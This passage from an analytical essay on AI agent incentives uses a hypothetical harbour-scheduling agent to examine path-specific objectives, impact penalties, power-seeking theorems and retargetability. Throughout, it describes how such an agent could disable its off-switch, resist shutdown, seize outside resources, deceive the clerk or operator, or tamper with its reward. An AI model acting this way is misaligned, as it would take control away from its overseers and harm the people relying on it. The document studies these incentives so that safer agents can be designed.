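Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change how the agent is scored but leave it able to affect the wider world. They divide the state into a robust part and a *delicate* part, such as a person's political beliefs, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They note that leaving the delicate part out of the reward function doesn't stop the agent from using it as a means, which is also true of a domain-only reward. They also allow designers to treat something as delicate because the system has a limited role, as when judges have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

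Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate variables. The *path-specific objective* is, up to a constant,

score(a) = expected utility if the agent takes a, but Z behaves as it would have after ā

Everything else responds to the agent's action *a* as usual. In the model used for scoring, no path leads from *a* to Z, so by the causal test the agent has no incentive to control Z. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An agent that optimises the path-specific score may therefore still affect Z, but not intentionally in this sense.

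Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Suppose instead that the person's position is treated as delicate, and the score is calculated as if they stay on the path. Pushing them and then trying the short path now scores 0, because in the scoring model they are still in the way. The long path still scores 1, so the agent takes it.

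If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately used the cleared path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They think this responsiveness is often desirable. However, the score gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

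To calculate the score, a designer has to know which variables matter and which of them affect which others. The designer must also choose a default and estimate how Z would behave under it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how Z normally changes, or holding Z at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence Z. When effects extend over several steps, experiments generally can't reveal the correct score. It can be calculated in a simulator, but calculating it elsewhere requires further assumptions.

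The delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommender systems whose users grow fonder of whatever topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But the drift continued, because recommending what users liked changed their tastes even though the agent had no incentive to change them. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

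### The harbour as a sealed room

A working harbour can't meet BoMAI's conditions. Ships and electricity cross its boundary all day, so the agent can affect outside events that affect the harbour within the same episode. A perfectly accurate world-model would represent this influence, and so would not be benign. That would make the space requirements assumption false, because the assumption would require the model to use more memory than itself. A harbour agent that believed outside influence was useless would be wrong, and better data might correct that belief.

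The harbour also has no natural point when rewards become final. The port authority could declare each day an episode, but if a clerk counts Monday's ships on Tuesday morning, the agent can raise Monday's reward by arranging for someone to influence the clerk overnight. An automatic count that is final at midnight would prevent this, but the agent could still divert the town's electricity at noon, before the count is final.

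Daily episodes would also make the agent neglect the harbour. An agent that maximises only today's reward never spends a day repairing the crane, even though the repair would raise loading from two ships a day to three. It loads 730 ships in a year, but would load 1,092 if it repaired the crane on the first day. Longer episodes would make the repair worthwhile, but they would also give the agent more time to benefit from outside influence.

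The port authority could come closer to the original design by using the agent only as a planner. An operator would sit in the sealed room with the agent and rate its proposed timetable for the next day before leaving. The closed domain would then be the room instead of the harbour. The reward would depend on how good the timetable looks to the operator, or on a simulation of the harbour whose errors the agent could exploit. If the agent detected signs of a coming storm, it would have the same reason to keep quiet as in Dai's medical example, since a warning might send the operator out to the quay.

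### The harbour with some paths left out

A path-specific objective suits an open harbour better, and it doesn't have to shorten the agent's planning. In the earlier example, calling the budget office means loading no ships today instead of two, but it brings a second tug crew that raises loading to three a day from tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.9, calling is worth 3 × 9 = 27 ships, and carrying on as usual is worth 20. If the budget office is delicate and the default is not to call, the call is scored as if the crew never comes. Calling then scores only 2 × 9 = 18, so the agent keeps loading two ships a day. It can still repair its crane, because that benefit doesn't pass through the office. If the office hires a crew for its own reasons, the agent will use it.

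The harbour gives up 7 discounted ships in exchange. That loss may be worth accepting to keep the agent out of politics, but the objective gives the agent no credit for the office's response, whether the agent lobbied or honestly reported that a tug was about to fail.

Treating everything outside the harbour as delicate would not work. Suppose the cranes run on diesel from an outside supplier. If the default is to do nothing, the agent is scored as if no diesel arrives even when it orders some, so ordering never raises its score. If the default is to place the usual order, the agent is scored as if the diesel arrives anyway, so it has no reason to order. In both cases the agent doesn't order and the tanks run dry. The score has to include deliveries that result from orders but exclude whatever the agent might gain by threatening the supplier's managers, which requires a much more detailed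 causal diagram.

The diagram may also be incomplete. If it omits a trade union that can influence the tug crews directly, the agent may still benefit from influencing the union, even though it gains nothing from influencing the budget office. The default, which is what the office would have decided that day without the agent's call, is also hard to estimate because nobody can observe it.

Measurement by others is a partial exception, because the designer may know exactly how the clerk counts ships. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals for preventing reward tampering are special cases of their method. One of these proposals evaluates future states with a frozen copy of the current reward function. The port authority could likewise score the agent's plans by the clerk's current method, even if the clerk's method later changes. The agent would then gain nothing by bribing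 the clerk to count differently. It could still gain by making an empty ship look full, because that would deceive even a clerk whose method had not changed.

When it isn't practical to close a path or leave it out, a designer could try to reduce what the agent would gain from it. The post *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences, such as a desire for reward itself, when this takes few resources and as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously. An agent that wanted only a high number in the clerk's report, and received one every day, would have little reason to seize the clerk's office. But it would also have no reason to load ships unless something else motivated it, and the proposal applies only where satisfying the preference doesn't make the system less useful.

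## Roles that restrict the agent's means as well as its ends

The designs so far reduce what the agent can gain by acting outside the harbour. Another approach is to give it a goal that also covers how it acts, as most human roles do. A harbour master has to get ships loaded using only the powers that come with the job, without forging a budget approval or diverting a hospital's electricity.

Two officials each want a second tug crew. The first cares only about harbour results and gets the crew with a forged letter. The second also cares about using authorised means and gets the crew with a genuine application. If both crews arrive on the same day and nobody discovers the forgery, the harbour and the region end up in practically the same condition. The first official has no preference between the two methods, but the second prefers the genuine application.

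An outside rule would leave the first official's goal unchanged, but for the second official, breaking the rule is itself a loss.

### Goals that rank histories

A reward function on states can't express the second official's preference, which ranks *action-observation histories*. Such a history lists everything the agent did and observed, in order: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, and so on. A simple version of the second official's goal assigns each history h the value

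u(h) = ships loaded in h − c × unauthorised actions in h

where c is the number of ships that one unauthorised action cancels out. Setting c to 0 gives the first official's goal. The formula needs the whole history because the same action can be authorised on one occasion and not on another. Sending out a tug may be fine after the harbour master has approved it and a breach of duty before.

If the state included a record of past actions, a goal that restricts the agent's means could be expressed as a goal about states. But the set of possible goals would be much larger, because goals could then reward any pattern of entries in the record. The size of this set matters for the counting argument.

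### Three classes of goal

Turner compared three classes of goal using an environment in which the agent sees a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions change nothing. With four pixels, dying leaves the agent one possible sequence of images, whereas flipping the second pixel first leaves it 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹.

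If goals rank *observation histories*, the sequences of images without the actions, almost every rearrangement of a goal favours staying alive, which Turner calls strong instrumental convergence. If goals rank only the final state, in which the agent then remains, a living agent has 16 possible final images and a dead agent has one. At least 16 in every 17 rearrangements then favour staying alive or are tied, which he calls moderate convergence. If goals rank action-observation histories, he finds no convergence.

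Chess programs show a similar contrast. A program that assigns random scores to positions still plays better the further ahead it searches, because a move that leaves it more options leads to more positions, and the highest score is more likely to be among them. A program that scores positions at random but looks only one move ahead has no tendency to favor moves that leave it more options.

### Why goals about actions split evenly

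A smaller example shows what happens to the convergence. On Monday the port authority orders its scheduling agent to shut down, and the agent can comply or disable the shutdown switch. On Tuesday and Wednesday it chooses a morning or an evening timetable each day. If it disabled the switch, its screen shows the timetable it chose. If it complied, the screen shows "off" and the agent's choices have no effect. The environment is deterministic, so the agent's actions determine what it observes.

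The agent can combine its choices for Tuesday and Wednesday in four ways, so four action-observation histories begin with complying and four begin with disabling the switch. We can pair each history with the one that has the same later choices but the other action on Monday. For example, "comply, morning, evening" pairs with "disable, morning, evening".

If a goal gives "comply, morning, evening" a value of 10 and every other history less, complying is optimal. Swapping the values within each pair makes "disable, morning, evening" worth 10, so disabling the switch becomes optimal. A second swap restores the original goal, so every goal that strictly favours complying has exactly one partner that strictly favours disabling, and vice versa. Eight different values can be assigned to the histories in 40,320 ways, and 20,160 of these favour each action.

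In the earlier proof, the swap guaranteed a result in only one direction because the larger set had options with no counterpart in the smaller one. Here both sets have four members, so it works in both directions. Removing the actions from the histories destroys this balance, because all four histories that begin with complying look the same on the screen:

| What the goal ranks | Outcomes after complying | Outcomes after disabling | Arrangements that favour disabling |
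|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The final state only | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

(The fractions assume that all the outcomes have different values, and the last row assumes that the agent remains in its final state and cares about its long-run average reward.)

The even split depends on a questionable modelling choice. In the model, a switched-off agent goes on "choosing" timetables, and goals can rank these empty choices. If the record ended when the agent shut down, complying would lead to one history and disabling to four, and the ratio would be 4 to 1 again. Turner makes a similar distinction between a log that records the agent's choices even after its destruction and a security camera that films the agent. With the camera, which is closer to how a real harbour keeps records, a destroyed agent can no longer affect the recording,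 so the usual arguments for staying alive apply.

The proof also covers only deterministic environments. Turner doubts that randomness would produce any interesting convergence for this class, but he leaves that case open because the answer depends on the kind of randomness.

### What the even split implies for a role

An even split is not reassuring, because half of the arrangements favour disabling the switch. It also can't be used to predict how an agent that respects its role will behave, because the class of action-history goals is so large. For any policy, the class contains a goal that makes the policy optimal by assigning 1 to the histories it produces and 0 to all others. One such goal rewards following the port authority's rules, and another rewards seizing the grid at the first opportunity. Most goals in the class assign unrelated numbers to different sequences of actions, so Turner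 compares the behaviour they favour to random twitching.

The first official's goal is also in the class, since a goal over histories need not depend on the actions. An agent with that goal has the same reason to disable the switch whichever class we place the goal in. The counting theorem therefore doesn't show whether the second official's agent would disable the switch. That depends on the size of c, which actions count as unauthorised, and how many ships the agent expects to gain.

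One can reply that real goals are not spread evenly over this class. Designers want results, so they write goals that give similar values to histories with similar results, and control is often useful for achieving such goals. Turner agrees that the goals people would want to give an agent are very structured, and he still expects instrumental convergence in practice.

The reply is harder to turn into a theorem. A natural attempt is to give simpler goals more weight, but some goals about actions are very simple. For example, "1 if the agent complies on Monday, otherwise 0" is short, and it is still short if "disables the switch" replaces "complies".

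Even if most goals favour disabling, those goals don't necessarily have most of the weight. Suppose that for one goal that favours complying there are 1,000 rearrangements that favour disabling. Each can be described as the original goal plus the number of a rearrangement, which takes about 10 extra bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, each rearrangement has about a thousandth of the original's weight, and all 1,000 together weigh about as much as the original. Each description must also include a method for finding the rearrangements, which lowers their total weight further. Some of the rearranged goals may have shorter descriptions of their own, so this doesn't prove that simple goals split evenly between complying and disabling.

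The reply is partly convincing for the harbour. Anyone who deploys a scheduler will want ships loaded, so the goal will almost certainly include results, and the even split gives no reassurance about that part of the goal. But the reply doesn't show that the duties in the other part are too weak to restrain the agent. Turner suggests that caring about future observations or states produces convergent incentives, and contrasts this with designs in which the agent picks each action by how far an overseer would approve of it.

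### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Listing every unauthorised action in advance is difficult. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a general penalty that doesn't need such a list. Their method, *Attainable Utility Preservation* (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best discounted total the agent could get if it took action a in state s and then pursued that auxiliary goal. The agent maximises

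R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the agent's task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose the agent could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. After seizing the grid, it could score 16 on one and 4 on the other. Each score changes by 6, for a total change of 12, and dividing that by the original total of 20 gives 0.6. At λ = 0.67, the agent loses about 0.4 points of reward.

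The formula includes increases in ability as well as decreases because avoiding shutdown counts as an increase. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch leaves it better able to pursue almost any goal. If the formula penalized only decreases, the agent could disable the switch without penalty.

The comparison with doing nothing restarts at each step. The 2019 paper explains why with the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compared the present with a world in which the robot had never acted, the robot would be penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. To avoid this, it could collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed.

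The experiments used five small grid environments. In one, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch, so the best outcome was for it to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished. The full version of AUP achieved the best outcome in all five. An ordinary learning agent did so in two, and an earlier method that penalises only losses in the ability to reach states did so in three, but neither accepted shutdown.

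A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent is on. At the discount factor in the experiments, 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points on that goal, and waiting one step first is worth 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1 point, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is 250. The full version fixes this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice.

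Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife, a video game with billions of possible states. The agent earns points by creating or removing certain cells, while fragile green patterns nearby earn it nothing. The measure of side effects is how far the agent disturbs those patterns. With one automatically generated auxiliary goal, AUP compared as follows with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

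| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---:|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |

The results are good but uneven, and the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. Agents trained with a cruder penalty on every change to the starting layout protected green patterns better than AUP agents did in the second and third tasks, but they earned less reward, and in the last task they usually earned none.

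AUP limits an agent's impact but does not enforce its role. If a forged letter and a genuine application would bring the same tug crew, they change the agent's abilities by about the same amount, so AUP would penalise them about equally. It may also penalise the agent for repairing the harbour's own crane, which is part of its job. Turner's dissertation presents both AUP and the power-seeking theorems, and in it he acknowledges that he has no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

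Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the original penalty method requires calculating the best result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees no limit on how often violations occur. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. Their method raises λ after a violation and lowers it after a safe action, which keeps the long-run rate of violations within a chosen target. In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent set up to misbehave. The method must detect violations to adjust λ, and a target above zero permits some violations.

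### Finite penalties and strict prohibitions

The second official's goal shows how the gain from an unauthorised action can outweigh the penalty for it. Suppose the penalty c is 20 ships, and seizing the grid, which is one unauthorised action, would let the harbour load one more ship every day from tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra ships are worth 9, so the agent leaves the grid alone. At 0.99, they are worth 99, so it seizes the grid for a net gain of 79 ships. If the grid allowed three extra ships a day, the agent with the 0.99 discount factor would seize it unless c were at least 297. A port authority that doesn't know how many more ships outside control could let the agent load can't tell whether its penalty is high enough.

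AUP has the same weakness because it compares each action with doing nothing from the *current* state. Once the agent has gained control of something, AUP no longer penalizes it for having that control. With the settings from the 2019 experiments, a takeover that doubles what the agent could achieve on every auxiliary goal incurs a one-time penalty of 0.67 points. In a task without an end, an extra 0.01 points at every later step would be worth 2.49 points, so the takeover would raise the agent's total score.

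Researchers can measure how much an agent will give up to avoid a harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) does this for agents built on large language models, which must spend fuel to avoid killing animals not mentioned in their instructions. Finding out whether trained models respect the limits of a role requires separate evidence.

Under a *strict prohibition*, the agent first compares its options by whether they involve unauthorised actions and considers ships only to break ties, so no number of ships can justify seizing the grid.

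A large enough finite penalty can have the same effect if the task's reward is bounded. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this to design agents that accept correction. The design ranks five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, limiting impact with a version of AUP, and doing the task. Their numerical weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the goals above it. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round model, an optimal agent of this kind waits for human permission and leaves the off-switch working. A second theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of failure over many rounds when the agent has learned the five goals only approximately.

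If the harbour can never load more than three ships a day, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted total is at most 300 ships. A penalty of 301 ships therefore rules out any action that is certain to be unauthorised. But if the agent thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that an action is unauthorised, the expected penalty is about 3 ships, and the agent will take the action for a gain of 4 unless it is strictly prohibited from *risking* a breach.

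That stricter rule can make an agent give up large benefits to avoid tiny risks. Suppose the rules are slightly unclear, so that asking the budget office for a second tug crew has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the agent's authority. An agent that puts avoiding breaches strictly first will not ask, even if the crew would be worth 99 ships. Nearly everything a scheduler does carries some such chance, so it may end up doing nothing. Strong penalties can have the same result. In the 2019 experiments, reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished, and in SafeLife a high enough λ made the agent stop moving.

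The port authority could instead prohibit only actions with more than a 1 per cent chance of being unauthorised. The agent could then take 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of being unauthorised, and the probability that at least one was unauthorised would be about 60 per cent.

Restricting an agent's means can also cause harm in emergencies. If a tanker is drifting towards the rocks and only the next port's tugs can reach it, an agent that is not allowed to call them will let it drift. A human harbour master would probably call them and explain afterwards. The authority can write an exception for emergencies, but the agent then benefits whenever a situation counts as an emergency, and may have a reason to exaggerate the danger or even cause it.

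The wording of the prohibition also matters. Suppose an agent must minimise the number of breaches in the harbour. If it expects its replacement to commit five, it can reduce the total by committing one now and disabling its off-switch, so a duty meant to restrain the agent gives it a reason to resist shutdown. If the duty is instead never to choose an unauthorised action itself, the successor's breaches don't count, and the agent has to leave the switch alone.

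## Retargetability and agents that can be assigned different roles

An agent with a strict duty never to choose an unauthorised action leaves its off-switch alone, however many ships are at stake. It would still comply if someone doubled the value of a ship or swapped the rewards of two timetables. Most of the agents in the counting arguments, by contrast, make different choices when their goals change. Turner and Tadepalli call this sensitivity *retargetability* and argue that it produces the majority for power-seeking, even if the agent doesn't choose optimally. Retargetability matters for the harbour because training rarely produces an optimal scheduler, and because the port authority may use a general model that could equally well have run something else.

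### Pac-Man without optimal play

Suppose a Pac-Man game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player at once, the player survives and finishes with a cherry, or the player survives and finishes with an apple. A *decision procedure* takes a setting, called its *parameter*, and returns a probability for each ending. The parameter can be a utility function that gives the three endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

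The table gives the probability that each of five procedures avoids the ghost under each of the six orders. The noisy procedure picks each ending with a probability proportional to e^(value/T), with the "temperature" T set to 1. The satisficer picks at random among endings worth at least 3.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Picks the best | Picks the worst | Noisy | Satisficer | Stubborn |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
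| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |

A player that picks the best ending survives in four of the six orders. A player that picks the worst ending also survives in four, because two of the three possible worst endings are fruits and only one is the ghost. The noisy player is more likely to survive than to die in four orders. The satisficer favours survival in two orders and is equally likely to survive or die in the other four.

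The stubborn procedure always goes to the ghost, whatever its parameter is. Rearranging the values doesn't change that, so the procedure isn't retargetable, and it still goes to the ghost when there are more ways to survive.

The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. One of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves the player, so the player survives under five of the six settings.

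They also prove that the earlier rule holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided the swaps that produce the copies leave the full set of options unchanged. Under that rule, n copies of the smaller set give a ratio of at least n to 1. The result covers every procedure in the table except the stubborn one. It also covers an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best, and a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its options.

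### The three conditions and the proof

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its parameter is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

The condition is that whenever the procedure favours A, the same rearrangement of its parameter makes it favour B. A procedure that never favours A meets this condition automatically, as does one that ignores its parameter and picks uniformly among the three endings.

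To get a ratio of n to 1, Turner and Tadepalli require n rearrangements, φ₁ to φₙ. Let Θ be the set of parameters that count as possible. For each orbit inside Θ, the same n rearrangements have to meet three conditions for every member θ that favours A:

1. Each φᵢ·θ makes the procedure favour B.
2. Each φᵢ·θ is also in Θ.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit that favour A.

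Theorem 3.6 states that if these conditions hold, each orbit inside Θ contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

The proof works by counting. Suppose k parameters in an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k distinct parameters, because φ₁ can be undone. All k favour B by condition 1 and lie inside Θ by condition 2. The same is true for φ₂ through φₙ, and by condition 3 the n groups don't overlap. The orbit therefore contains at least n × k parameters that favour B. In the Pac-Man table, for a player that picks the best ending, k and n are both 2. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's turns the top two rows into two of the others, and swapping it with the apple's instead gives the remaining two.

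Turner and Tadepalli give an example of what goes wrong when the groups do overlap. An artificial procedure goes to the ghost for three of the six orders and to a fruit for the other three. In each of the three ghost orders, swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's makes the procedure go to a fruit instead, so there are six such swaps. But they lead to only three different orders, each reached twice. Counting swaps would suggest that fruit orders outnumber ghost orders 2 to 1, when the true ratio is 1 to 1.

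### Learning to leave the first room

A training process is also a decision procedure in this sense. Its parameter is the reward function, and its outcome is the trained policy's behavior.

Turner and Tadepalli's simplest case is a learner that chooses only its first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It can go up, down, left or right, or jump. It tries moves for 100 rounds, mostly repeating the one with the best reward so far and exploring with probability ε. The chance that it ends up with the best move is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 92 per cent if ε is 0.1. Swapping the reward for going down with the reward for any other move then changes which move it learns, so at least four times as many reward arrangements lead it to learn some other move as lead it to learn to go down. With only ten rounds, the guaranteed chance of learning the best move is just 22 per cent,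 which is too low to support the argument.

Leaving the first room takes a long series of correct moves. Suppose the reward is again a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, and the weights are positive and all different. A player that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with one key. If the learner can also explore the three rooms to the right, the player can finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key.

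Turner and Tadepalli reason that if training produces a player that stays, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, because otherwise the player would have gone for the sword. Suppose the key has a weight of 5 and the sword a weight of 2. Swapping the weights makes the same training process produce a player that leaves.

A sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone under any positive weights, so a perfect player would always leave, with no need for a swap. The swap matters for an imperfect learner, for example one that can reliably fetch either item but not both. This reasonably describes many learners, though Turner and Tadepalli call this part of their analysis only semi-formal.

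The conditions fail if Θ includes the setting where all four weights are zero. With that setting, the player gets no reward signal and tends to stay where it started. Rearranging the weights doesn't change them, which is also true when they are equal and positive.

A weak learner can't be retargeted. DQN, a well-known deep learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, which means it never picked up the first key. The player needs that key to leave the first room, and all the other items are outside. Every reward DQN received in training was therefore zero, and would have been zero whatever the items were worth. Its players stay in the first room for every setting of the weights, so in this game DQN is no more retargetable than the procedure that always goes to the ghost.

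Go-Explore, a later algorithm that remembers how to get back to places it has found, probably explores well enough to reach the whole level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms generally become more retargetable as they become more impressive. In their example, a game gives 1 point for staying at the start and nothing for anything else. Any reasonable learner will master it by standing still, but if the point moves to the end of the game, only a very good learner will earn it. Writing in 2022, they thought that the trained agents of the time were harmless because the agents couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to resist their designers, not because resisting wouldn't serve the agents' goals.

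If the port authority trains the harbour agent in a simulator that contains only berths and cranes, even an excellent learner will never encounter the grid. A reward for controlling the grid could then not affect what it learns, just as a reward for the sword could not affect DQN. A general model is harder to confine in this way because it may have learned about grids before anyone gave it a harbour to run.

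### When only first-room items count

Now suppose the reward is domain-only and the domain is the first room. The key can have any weight, but the sword, torch and amulet must have weight 0.

Suppose the key is worth 5 and training produces a player that takes it and stays. To retarget the training process, we would swap the key's weight with the sword's, making the key worth 0 and the sword worth 5. That setting would make the player leave the room, so condition 1 still holds. But the setting isn't in Θ, so condition 2 fails. The same is true of swaps with the torch and the amulet. The orbit inside Θ has shrunk from four members to just the original setting, which makes the player stay.

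We can no longer conclude that, among the rewards the designers might choose, at least as many produce a player that leaves as produce one that stays. We also lose the ratio of at least 3 to 1 that we would have had with the whole level available. The theorem is still true for the larger set of weights, but the designers are no longer choosing from that whole set.

We still have no proof that the player will stay in the room. If other rooms hold more keys and the reward counts every key, the player has a good reason to leave. It may also leave by accident, or because it was trained poorly.

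Dropping optimality also weakens the protection that a small cost gives. In the example with two timetables and three new ways of sharing electricity, an optimal agent with a domain-only goal leaves the grid alone if taking it over costs anything at all. Suppose instead that the agent picks among the eight end states by the noisy rule, and that taking over the grid lowers the reward by c. Each timetable is available once without a takeover and three times with one, so the odds are

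takeover : no takeover = 3 × e^(−c/T) : 1

If c is 0, the agent takes over the grid with probability 3/4, as it did when it broke ties at random. It is more likely to leave the grid alone than to take it over only when c is greater than T × ln 3, or about 1.1 times the temperature. With 1,000 ways of sharing electricity, c would have to be greater than about 6.9 times the temperature. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the agent picks an end state and then works out how to reach it. But they show that the size of the outside world, which made no difference to an optimal agent with a harbour goal, can matter again when the agent's choices are noisy.

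### What exactly is retargetable

In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the process that produces policies, and power-seeking to a trained policy. In this sense, a scheduler's training process may be retargetable, but the finished scheduler is not. Each setting of the reward produces a different player. If three out of four settings produce players that leave the room, that result describes four players, only one of which has been trained.

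They add that a reward function doesn't necessarily describe the goal of the agent it trains. Reward changes the agent's network during training, but the trained agent may pursue something else. They think different rewards would probably give a capable agent different internal goals, but they label this as speculation.

A general model has a second kind of parameter, the instruction it is given. The port authority writes "schedule the ships in this harbour", but it could have written "balance the load on the grid" without retraining the model. If the decision procedure is the trained model and θ is the instruction, a single trained model can be retargetable in this sense.

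Retargetability also depends on which two sets of outcomes we compare. A model might switch from harbour work to grid work when its instruction changes, yet accept shutdown under every instruction. It would then be retargetable between jobs but not between accepting and resisting shutdown. A well-designed role would require roughly this, and Theorem 3.6 doesn't rule it out. However, Turner and Tadepalli's result about expected utilities implies that a model can't achieve it by weighing outcomes alone if its possible goals include every rearrangement of the outcomes' values. Either some goals have to be excluded, or the model has to respond to something besides the value of outcomes, such as whether an action is authorised.

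### Which goals to count for a general model

Suppose a general model is running on the harbour's computer and can manage exactly one of four places: the harbour, the grid, the tug company or the next port. A goal assigns each place a weight, and the model manages the place with the highest weight. The example is artificial, but it has the same structure as the four items in the game, and we can count the possible goals in several ways.

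If we count only goals that belong to the harbour role, all the weight is on the harbour, so the model stays there and there are no goals from other roles to swap in.

If we count every role the model could be given, the weight can be on any of the four places. The model is still on the harbour's computer, so three of the four roles send it elsewhere. All the swaps are allowed, and Theorem 3.6 gives a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of leaving.

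This ratio depends on changing which place the goal concerns while the model stays where it is. In practice, an operator who wants the grid balanced will install the model at the grid and give it authority there, so it starts where its goal applies and has no reason to leave. When the starting place and permissions change along with the goal, none of the four roles favours leaving. The theorem doesn't cover this comparison because it varies only the parameter.

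We could also count every goal that training might have produced. Suppose the model has four different positive weights, one for each place, which can be arranged in 24 ways. If training took place only in the harbour, a model with any of these goals would have done the work equally well, so training wouldn't have selected among them. The harbour has the highest weight in only 6 arrangements, and the other 18 favour leaving. If training also gave the model chances to leave for each of the other places, and rewarded it only when it stayed, only those 6 goals would be consistent with the training.

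| Goals counted | Favour staying | Favour leaving |
|---|---:|---:|
| The harbour role only | 1 | 0 |
| All four roles, with the model always starting at the harbour | 1 | 3 |
| All four roles, with the model starting where it is assigned | 4 | 0 |
| Goals that fit training inside the harbour | 6 | 18 |
| Goals that also fit training with chances to leave | 6 | 0 |

Which row applies depends on what we don't know. If the port authority is sure that the model's goal is the harbour goal, the first row applies. The model's ability to run grids is then irrelevant, because being able to do another job doesn't give it a reason to do it.

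The second row describes a mistake or an attack. Most of the wrong instructions someone could give the model on the harbour's computer will send it out of the harbour. A port authority has good reason to worry about this, since a single line of text might be enough, but the remedy is to control who can write instructions and what the model can reach from that computer.

The last two rows apply when the authority knows how the model behaved in training but not what goal it acquired. This seems to me the most important case for a general model, and the counting argument is strongest here. Even here, the ratio of 3 to 1 only counts candidates, and training may be much more likely to produce some of them than others.

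Turner and Tadepalli argue that a useful general agent can be directed to many tasks, that this flexibility suggests retargetability, and that retargetability tends to produce power-seeking. The last step holds if many of the tasks need outcomes that only a powerful agent can reach, but their argument doesn't distinguish such tasks from ones that need little power. A model that could serve as a harbour scheduler, a librarian or a bookkeeper is very flexible, though each of those jobs may need little power.

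### Where the results do not apply

Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI agents that seek power over the world. They do not yet see how to apply Theorem 3.6 to some more realistic settings, such as environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. They also list three situations in which the results are not worrying or do not apply.

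Power-seeking might be welcome in an AI system whose aims match human interests. For example, we might want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation, and a port authority might be glad if its scheduler arranged a backup generator. Some researchers say, however, that nobody yet knows how to ensure such a match in highly intelligent agents.

Another is a system whose decisions are not retargetable. The harbour agent's decisions about shutdown are an example, because it accepts shutdown under every instruction. DQN's decisions in the first room are also not retargetable, but only because it is too weak to leave.

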